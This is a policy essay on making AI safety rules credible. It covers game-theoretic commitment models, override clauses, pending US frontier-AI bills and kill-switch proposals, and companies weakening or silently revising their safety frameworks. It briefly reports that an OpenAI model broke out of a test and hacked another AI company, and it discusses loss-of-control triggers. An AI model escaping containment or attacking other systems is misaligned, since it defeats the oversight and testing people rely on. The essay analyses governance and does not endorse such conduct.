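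Congress can weaken a statute without repealing it by denying the money to enforce it. Federal law still bans marijuana, but since 2014 Congress's annual spending laws have forbidden the Justice Department to use funds to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. An AI testing office that depends on annual appropriations faces the same risk. Fees from the companies it oversees are a safer source of funding, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already runs on fees from the national banks it supervises. The fee should be a fixed charge on every covered company, so that no lab can threaten to take its money elsewhere.

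### May one legislature bind the next?

Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years, because one generation should not bind the next. James Madison replied in 1790 that people would not work steadily or improve their property if they couldn't tell which laws would last, and that the uncertainty would favour shrewd people over everyone else.

Courts in Britain and the United States have mostly agreed with Jefferson that a legislature generally cannot pass an ordinary law that its successor is unable to repeal. This matters more for AI than for most subjects because next year's legislators will probably know much more about the technology. A threshold such as 10^26 operations may soon cover the wrong models, so it should not be permanent.

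But a legislature can make its successor pay for changing the law. During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by promising the buyers lenient accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, and several of the banks collapsed. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law but that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

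A government could offer labs a similar contract, promising to refund part of the cost of required testing facilities if it repealed the requirement within, say, five years. It should not promise lenient rules, as the bank regulators did, because it would then have to pay compensation for tightening them if a model turned out to be more dangerous than expected. Compensation also has to be enforceable, and Spain's unpaid awards show how long a government can delay payment.

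### Chips and models

A 2018 act already governs American chip exports, but it has not kept the rules stable. Officials stopped and restarted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip under the act, because Congress gave them the power to control exports without requiring any particular control. Writing chip limits into the act would make them last, but perhaps too long, since Nvidia designed chips that avoided the 2022 limits within months.

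Congress could instead slow down the loosening. Under a 2017 law, the president must report to Congress before lifting certain sanctions on Russia and then usually wait 30 days. When the Treasury moved to lift sanctions on the aluminium company Rusal in December 2018, the House voted 362–53 to stop it. The Senate voted 57–42, three votes short of the 60 it needed, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions. Even if the resolution had passed, the president could have vetoed it. Exporters learned that the Affiliates Rule was going from a remark in a television interview. A similar law for chips would have given them a month's notice, but it would probably not have saved the rule. Statutes can make compute rules more predictable, but they are unlikely to stop a president who wants to trade the rules for something.

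Statutes suit model-access rules much better. States can pass them without waiting for the federal government, courts can check compliance with most of the duties, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models have survived one determined round of deregulation. Existing laws are weak in content, with small fines and frameworks that the companies write themselves. Legislators who want stronger laws should require independent tests, let compliant companies sue competitors that break the rules, and avoid start dates that depend on work others may not finish.

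## Rules that allow for emergencies

A statute that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct, and AI changes fast enough to make parts of almost any statute wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has had this problem with its own policies. If it sets a list of safety requirements for future models in advance, minor items can take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite such a list in a day, but Congress may need years to amend a statute.

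The economist Susanne Lohmann answered a version of this objection in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). She kept Rogoff's strict central banker but let the government overrule the banker by taking a known, burdensome step, such as explaining itself publicly or winning a vote in parliament. A government will take that step in a severe crisis and accept the banker's decisions the rest of the time.

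### The price of an override

In this example, the central banker's weight on inflation is 4, the government's is 1, and people expect inflation of 0.5. A crisis then threatens to cut output by s points. The government also wants 2 points of extra output, so inflation would have to reach A = s + 2.5 to give it all the output it wants.

The banker chooses inflation of A/5. Output then falls short by 0.8A, so the government's loss is 0.64A² for output plus 0.04A² for inflation, or 0.68A². If the government chose for itself, it would pick inflation of A/2 and its loss would be 0.5A². Overruling her would therefore reduce its loss by 0.18A².

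If an override imposes a loss of 20 on the government, it is worthwhile only when A is above about 10.5, which means a crisis of more than about 8 points. In a crisis of 5 points, the government would gain about 10 from an override, so it does not override the banker. In a crisis of 10 points, it would gain 28, so it overrides.

The banker can do this calculation too. In the 10-point crisis, she would like inflation of 2.5 and the government would like 6.25. She chooses about 3.1, which reduces the government's gain from overruling her to 20, too little to make it worthwhile. The government gets a softer policy in the worst crises without ever using its power to overrule her.

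These figures hold expectations fixed at 0.5. In Lohmann's full model, people know that the banker will give way in a severe crisis, so they expect a little more inflation from the start. Because the government always wants extra output, a crisis of 8 points is enough to make the banker give way, but a boom has to exceed 13 points. The table shows where expectations settle for different override costs, using the same shocks as before (standard deviations of 2 and 5 points of output).

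| Cost of an override | Average inflation, large shocks | Average loss, moderate shocks | Average loss, large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override possible | 0.50 | 7.0 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 7.0 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 6.9 | 19.3 |
| 0, so the government decides | 2.00 | 10.0 | 20.5 |

A penalty of 20 for overruling the banker changes little, because few crises are bad enough for the government to accept it. A penalty of 5 works better than either a banker whom nobody can overrule or a government that is free to choose. Lohmann proved more generally that the best penalty is above zero but not prohibitive.

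Real override clauses have worked much as she predicted. Since 1967, Canada's finance minister has been able to give the central bank a written directive, which the minister must publish, but no minister has ever issued one. The British Treasury can direct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances". Its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government used the power in 2008 or 2020.

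An override that is too easy to use defeats the rule. In 1995 Congress ordered the US embassy in Israel to move to Jerusalem by 1999, but let the president postpone the move for six months at a time by reporting that national security required it. Presidents of both parties kept postponing the move until the embassy relocated in 2018.

After the *Slaughter* ruling, a president can fire most officials with delegated authority, so any obstacle to overriding a federal AI rule has to come from procedure. A statute could require each override order to have a published finding and an expiry date, and let a court cancel an order that lacked either.

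### Rules with conditions built in

Legislators can reduce the need for overrides by writing likely changes into the rule. An if-then commitment ties a safeguard to a measured ability of the model. For example, if a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack on its own, its developer must secure the weights to a certain standard before releasing the model. The requirements get stricter as models improve, without an official having to amend the rule.

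Companies wrote the first versions of these commitments. The abilities listed in Google DeepMind's 2024 framework include fully automating opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should publish such commitments while they are still vague, because the realistic alternative is usually no commitment. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

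Karnofsky doubts that governments can revise their rules in the same way. Every amendment means a new political fight, possibly after the balance of power has shifted, and an agency's powers are hard to take back. He suggests laws that require companies to publish their risk practices and accept outside audits, but let the companies decide the details. SB 53 works roughly like this, so labs can rewrite their own conditions. A legislature could instead write the safeguards into law and leave only the testing to experts. A lab could then predict its duties by testing its own model, with less need to guess what the next officials will want.

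Compute thresholds are a cruder condition, because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then in two years a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10^25. SB 53 would not cover that model unless the legislature had lowered the threshold.

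Merger law has a better method for updating thresholds. Companies must notify the US government of mergers above a certain size, and since 2005 that threshold has changed each year with gross national product, under a formula that Congress wrote in 2000. An AI threshold could similarly follow a published estimate of how much computing it takes to reach a fixed score on a set of tests. A falling threshold would gradually cover universities and small firms, so the law would also need a revenue floor like California's.

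Some dangers will not fit any formula, but a government can still agree on its crisis powers in advance. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, recommend that governments decide beforehand who may act in an AI crisis and under what conditions, subject to democratic accountability. They studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19, and concluded that crisis responses work best when they build on existing institutions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no power designed for a dangerous model, so it used export law instead.

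### How far a promise should vary

A rule that depends on later events gives companies a reason to wait for those events. In *Providing Certainty*, Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026) work out how much a government should let its promise vary with them when it also wants companies to invest early.

Their example can be applied to a testing facility. The facility costs a lab 6 and is worth 1 to the lab in each of two years, so the lab will build it this year only if it expects a subsidy of at least 4. The government will pay the subsidy next year. By then everyone will know whether public money is plentiful or scarce, which are equally likely. Each unit of subsidy costs the government 1 if money is plentiful and 2 if it is scarce.

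The cheapest promise is to pay 8 if money is plentiful and nothing if it is scarce, but only to a lab that builds this year. The lab expects to receive 4, so it builds, and the government expects to spend 4.

If the government cannot make the subsidy depend on when the lab built, the lab can wait a year and build only if the subsidy will be 8, for an average profit of 1.5. To stop it from waiting, the government has to narrow the gap between the two subsidies. The best it can do is promise 5 if money is plentiful and 3 if it is scarce. The lab still expects 4 and breaks even, but the government's expected cost rises to 5.5. A flat promise of 4 would also stop the lab from waiting, but would cost 6.

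The general model has any number of periods. News arrives publicly, and once it turns bad it stays bad. The company makes one irreversible investment. The government can tie its policy to the news but not to when the company invests. Under these assumptions, the best policy varies with events, but less than it would if the government could reward early investment directly. This holds even if companies don't dislike risk. The government offers certainty only to remove the reward for waiting, although the government and the company together would be better off with less certainty.

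Choi and colleagues also assume that the government keeps its promise, so their result helps a government choose a promise but not make it believable. They justify the assumption about timing by noting that governments rarely observe individual firms' investments. With about five frontier labs to oversee, a regulator can observe them. It could give each lab a dated certificate when its facility passes inspection and pay according to the date, which would leave the regulator freer to change the rule as evidence arrives. The certificate needs a date because, in their model, learning only that a company has invested at some point does not help the government.

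### The pending bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious federal bills on frontier AI that were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes a narrower bill on emergency shutdowns and a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers.

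| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would have to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce Secretary | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Nothing, since every covered release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The Commerce Secretary | A "serious and immediate danger" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | A loss of control, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
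| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

The FRONTIER Act, led by Representative Lori Trahan, comes closest to Lohmann's design. Her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the secretary could first issue a provisional order, giving the lab notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless renewed. The attorney general could ask a federal court in Washington to enforce an order, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

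The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models was well within the time limit for a provisional order, so the act might not have shortened it. But Commerce would have had to either offer Anthropic a chance to fix the flaw or explain why the flaw was too urgent to wait.

Time limits on emergency powers are weak if the president can keep renewing them. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force because presidents have renewed it every year. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Under the British clause, the government's order lapses unless Parliament votes for it. A FRONTIER order could likewise lapse after, for example, two renewals unless Congress extended it.

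Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, no covered model could launch without approval, which would reverse the normal position. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. A lab would at least know that it needed permission, but its launch date would depend on how fast the government worked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. If five labs each sought to release six models a year and the regulator could review only twenty, the other ten would have to wait or launch with a superficial review.

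The SAFE AI Act grants the broadest powers of the three and has the only Republican sponsor. Government evaluators would work inside the labs, and CAISI could limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow. One sponsor says the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would adapt by giving CAISI discretion, which the next president could use to remove the limits.

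The draft's timing is also a problem, because the secretary could halt models almost immediately but most other measures would start 18 months later. Until then, officials could stop a model without the standards and resident evaluators they are supposed to rely on to decide when to do so. Congress could start the evaluators' access first, since that doesn't require a finished standard.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after news that an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and hacked another AI company. The bill would require labs to include a way to shut down their models. The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Ignoring an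 order could cost a lab $20 million a day, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. That is about 15% of daily revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion a year.

The damage threshold, described in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, is the easiest condition in the table to check because it refers to harm that has already happened. For the same reason, it can't trigger an order in time to prevent that harm. A loss of control can trigger an order before anyone is hurt, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which incidents and models count, and could later change those decisions.

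### Amodei's plans and the charge of capture

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of large models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with protections against political favouritism. He compared this role to that of aviation regulators.

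In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added proposals for evaluators inside the labs and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. The law would require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, a comparison that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites from Reuters.

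A fixed wait before a lab can use a much stronger model has an advantage over an emergency power, because it applies to every such model and no official has to find a danger first. Evaluators inside the lab could check whether staff had started using the new model too early. "Much stronger" would be hard to define, since a lab could release many small improvements and never trigger the wait. The rule would need to measure the total gain since the last model that went through a wait.

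Critics suspect that Anthropic's proposals serve its own interests. Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that the company would be accused of trying to lock in its dominance. David Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic.

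The worry has a basis, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller lab's revenue. A $10 million assessment takes 0.02% of revenue at a lab that earns $50 billion and 2% at one that earns $500 million. The usual answer is to exempt small companies through thresholds based on compute or revenue. The wait would also delay Anthropic, and it would set back a leading lab at least as much as a lab without a much stronger model to use. So the November plan doesn't look like a simple attempt to shut out competitors, though every leading lab would gain if a wait slowed the companies just behind it.

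Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, gives better grounds for suspicion. Labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a court that owed no deference to its judgment or the evaluators'. The draft required the court to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the lab, its users and the public, but did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

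Under the draft bill, Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, and the bill would have preempted state laws on frontier AI. Only Congress could then have tightened the rules. In Lohmann's terms, the cost of overriding the rules to increase safety would have been close to prohibitive.

A company that had lost two models for 18 days without written reasons had good reason to want a judge involved. Its motive doesn't settle whether the proposal is sound. A court could review an emergency order within days while still giving the government some deference. After the criticism, Anthropic said that the language on state laws was not precise enough and that it would revise it.

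### When the trigger fails

The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that the SAFE outline's "serious and immediate danger" is a matter of judgment, not measurement. The state shutdown power that California officials proposed in November 2026 has the same weakness, since it would apply in an "emergency". An official who wants to act can read almost any incident into such words, so they barely constrain an override. A timid official can read the same words as excluding everything, and labs cannot prepare for either reading.

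A precise number does not help if nobody can measure it. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines catastrophic risk to include a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Nobody can count casualties before a disaster, so officials have to rely on tests of what a model can do.

When dangerous models are rare, many of the models such tests flag will be safe. Suppose 20 models in every 1,000 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so a flagged model has only a 16% chance of being dangerous. If a second, equally accurate test with independent errors also flags it, the chance rises to 62%. This is a good reason for the FRONTIER Act's two steps. One alarming result can justify a short provisional order,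 but a longer order should require a new test by different people.

The trigger also fails if the person who judges it has a stake in the answer, as the factory-paid auditors in Gujarat did. The White House's new AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report, so the labs, like the factories, will choose their own auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private auditing industry. But a Commerce Secretary who wants American models to win could still ignore the testers' findings, so the statute should require the secretary to publish them.

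The country that a compute rule targets may be able to trigger an exception to it. China's rare earth controls in October 2025 were the kind of large shock that exceptions exist for, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in response. If Congress passed a law allowing a suspension only while another country blocks a listed material, exporters would know when the rule would stop and restart, but Beijing would also know which materials to block. An exception to a chip rule should therefore depend on something the target cannot cause, such as an American shortage of the chips or evidence that the controlled chip no longer matters for training frontier models.

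## Reputation of governments and companies

Emergency clauses help only if there is a rule to suspend. California makes companies follow their safety frameworks but lets them rewrite the contents, and many government promises are backed only by an official's word. Companies and officials keep such promises only while they would lose more than they would gain by breaking them. The inflation model covered a single round, so the government had nothing to lose afterwards. Officials, exporters and labs, however, deal with one another for years, so they can lose something later if they break a promise.

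### Keeping a promise year after year

In the inflation model, the government lost 4 by keeping a believed promise, 2 by breaking it and 8 once nobody believed it. If the same round repeats every year, and people who have been fooled distrust the government for one year and then trust it again, breaking the promise reduces the government's loss by 2 this year and raises it by 4 next year. The government therefore keeps the promise if it gives next year's loss at least half the weight of this year's. Barro and Gordon work through this case in their companion paper on reputation.

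A government that gives next year a weight of 0.9 compares a gain of 2 from breaking its promise with a loss of 3.6, so it keeps its word. If it also has an even chance of losing office and does not care what its successor suffers, the weight falls to 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and the loss falls to 1.8. The gain from breaking the promise is then larger than the loss, and because people can see this, nobody believes the promise. This government would need at least a 56% chance of staying in office to be believed.

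The government could still make a slightly weaker promise, such as inflation of x instead of zero. Breaking that promise would lower its loss by (2 − x)²/2 in the first year and raise its loss by 4 − x² a year later. With a weight of 0.45, the lowest believable promise is about 0.11 and the loss is 4.01, almost as good as under a perfect rule. With a weight of 0.25, the lowest believable promise is 0.67 and the loss is 4.44. A government with a weak reputation therefore does better to promise a little less than the ideal policy.

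The threshold of 0.5 depends on how long people remember and whether they notice.

| What people do after a broken promise | Weight on next year needed to keep the promise |
|---|---|
| Distrust the government for one year | 0.50 |
| Distrust it for two years | 0.37 |
| Distrust it for good | 0.33 |
| Distrust it for one year, but notice only 70% of broken promises | 0.71 |
| Distrust it for one year, but notice only half | 1.00 |

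The government with a weight of 0.45 would keep its promise if companies stayed suspicious for two years. If companies notice only half of all broken promises, even a very patient government will break its promises.

An upcoming election can lead a government to break a promise long before voting day. Suppose people forgive a broken promise after three months and the government decides each quarter whether to keep it. In the last quarter before an election it might lose, the government gives the next quarter a weight of about 0.49, so it breaks the promise. People expect this, so the government has no trust to protect in the quarter before and breaks the promise then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, back to its first in office. Longer memories prevent this, because a government that won the election would still be distrusted for breaking the promise.

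Trust is also harder to rebuild than to keep if people wait to see proof. A government that nobody believes has a loss of 8 a year. To be believed, it must first keep inflation at zero while wages are still set for inflation of 2. Its loss is 16 in that year and 4 a year afterward. This is worthwhile only if the government weighs next year's loss at least 0.67 times as heavily as this year's. The US government is in roughly this position on chips, after four tightenings and four loosenings in less than two years. An administration that wanted exporters to prepare for its next chip rule might first have to enforce one against companies that had not prepared, and put up with their complaints.

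Companies have no elections, and a founder may run a lab for decades, so a lab should be better able than a president to keep a long-term promise. But keeping the promise is hard because a rival may overtake the lab in the meantime.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since written similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI. Anthropic's policy tied groups of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to what models could do. If a model was about to reach a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and release.

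Anthropic's pledge always had an escape clause. The 2023 version let the company loosen its own limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if even one other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

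Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the implied pledge to pause.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general pledge to pause |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | A company commitment at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards set in advance | For two levels beyond current models | For the next level only |
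| Models that automate AI research | A case that risks are acceptable, from the lower of two thresholds | One higher threshold, with the case recommended to the industry |
| Public reporting | Reports tied to particular models and thresholds | A risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing protections, mainly against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge and a long laboratory trial did not settle whether they were dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone, since meeting the strictest security standard proposed by RAND, a research organisation, probably requires help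 from national security agencies.

Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, had pushed for the change for about a year. In his view, the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a reason to conclude their models were harmless, because admitting otherwise could have forced a pause that rivals would ignore. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he felt the pressure. He also expects a long period in which a lab can neither show that its models are safe nor persuade outsiders that they are dangerous. He thinks a lab that paused then would look alarmist, and some of its competitors would be pleased. He thinks public targets work when they are hard but reachable, and credits the policy with making Anthropic build strong defences against jailbreaks. He concedes that the company let people believe its promise to pause was firmer than it was.

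Kydland and Prescott would have predicted much of this. In 2023 Anthropic's models were far from the thresholds, and the pledge required little of the company. It encouraged other companies to write frameworks, which legislators then required. By 2026 the models were close to the thresholds, those benefits had already arrived, and Anthropic had more to lose by keeping the pledge than by dropping it. Some of its reasons for dropping it were based on new information, especially about how badly existing tests measure danger. But it had already anticipated that rivals might not pause, and had written an escape clause for that case.

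Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic would still assess itself. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either fallen behind or invoked the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. They preferred an open admission to a promise the company would not keep, and valued the new risk reports because they cover models used only inside the company.

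Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pledge with narrower promises about "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it cannot yet make a strong case for safety and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that case and it cannot match them. Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, which is the case that worries people most. The new promises cover much less than the old one but, judging by the repeated game, they should be easier to believe, since Anthropic would not have to fall behind a reckless rival to keep them.

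Anthropic can change its safety commitments again. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

### Changes that nobody announces

A change to a commitment can damage a reputation only if people notice it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how many changes people could notice. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and compared 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the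 revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

The company had published an account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. Readers could not fully identify 252 of these changes (64%). The company had mentioned only the general topic of 134 of them and gave no sign of the other 118, which are 30% of all 392. The table includes nine of the twelve revisions.

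| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
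| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |

When companies changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document 75% of the time. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and counting them all as strengthenings lowers it to 48%. Companies also disclosed weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Readers could not fully identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a threshold for automated research partly as doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It dropped the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

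Claude models did most of the coding, which is a concern because Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies in the study. Zhu first reviewed 244 of the 710 codings, then every one on which repeat runs disagreed, but no other person coded the texts independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50, which gave unannounced shares of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's final codes. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its existence. Counting by sections of a document instead of single commitments gives 49%. We have no comparable figure for other industries.

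If the 30% were the chance of a broken promise going unnoticed, the weight a company needs would be 0.71 in the table of thresholds. If that chance were 64%, reputation would not make a company keep any promise. Anyone can compare two versions of a framework, and people noticed the end of Anthropic's pause pledge the day it happened. But hardly anyone noticed that version 3.0 also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Reputation probably protects a framework's best-known promises but does little for the rest.

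California has required companies to justify material changes since January 2026, but this has not visibly helped. Companies failed to fully announce 60% of changes in revisions before that date and 67% in revisions after it. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction, or simply a marked-up copy. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but not of version 3.0.

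In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%. They also tracked revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to telling law enforcement immediately about certain threats, but by August it had changed both commitments to things it "may" do. Google DeepMind began allowing itself to justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors. Neither company clearly explained its changes.

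Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as the exception, because the company gave its reasons at length. This is consistent with Zhu's count of 58 changes that readers could not fully identify, since Anthropic explained the decision most likely to be disputed but did not explain many smaller ones.

### Promises to the White House

A company's practice can improve even as its written framework gets weaker, so its conduct matters too. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, including commitments to test models before release and protect their weights. Apple joined in 2024. President Trump repealed Biden's executive order but left these commitments in place.

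*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but that is inconsistent with its scores for individual companies.

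These figures measure what companies have shown the public, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. A lab may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some companies also scored easily on labelling AI-made audio and images because they make neither. Even so, no one was checking whether companies kept their commitments, and the pattern matches what the repeated game predicts when breaches are hard to see. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety work, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Forum members deal with each other and with governments often, so they have more reputation at stake. They are also bigger, with more staff to do the work and write about it.

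### When rivals can restrain each other

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pledge was that a lab cannot safely slow down alone. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down together without a law requiring it.

In the model, each company chooses how fast to develop, from zero to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, slower than that maximum. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Each company can see what the other has built.

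Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's own profits by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%. Safety knowledge advances at half that speed, and the risk of disaster is the same however far the companies outpace that knowledge. Profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race and by 5% if both keep to the pace of safety knowledge. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, and if the yearly risk of disaster is below 5%, each company will race whatever the other has promised.

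If the risk is above 15% a year, the leading company would slow down even if its rival kept racing. The leader determines how far the frontier is ahead of safety, and dropping from full speed to half reduces its growth by 15 points. A race between the two therefore cannot last.

Between 5% and 15%, either racing or keeping pace with safety can last. If each company expects the other to race, both race. But if they agree to keep pace with safety, and to race permanently after any breach, neither gains by breaking the agreement. A government's repeated promise to the public works the same way. Both companies are better off if both keep pace with safety, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

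The agreement depends on each company believing that pacing is better than racing. If one company puts the risk at 3% and the other at 12%, the first will race even if the second is right. Anthropic says tests cannot yet settle whether its models have crossed a dangerous threshold, so companies could easily disagree by that much.

Secrecy also makes an agreement harder to keep. In another version of the model, each company sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases an AI model, so a company can race in secret and build a lead before anyone reacts. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15%, companies facing a yearly risk of 6% can sustain pacing only if new AI models become visible within about a year. At a yearly risk of 10%, the delay can be nearly six years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators see work inside the labs. Their calculation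 assumes that a hidden AI model does no harm until its release. The OpenAI model that broke out of a test in July 2026 is a clear counterexample.

The model has no third competitor, so it doesn't cover what happens when Chinese labs stay outside an American agreement. Its companies also ignore harm to everyone else. If real labs care about that harm, they would accept restraint at lower risks than the companies in the model do.

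### Asking to be bound

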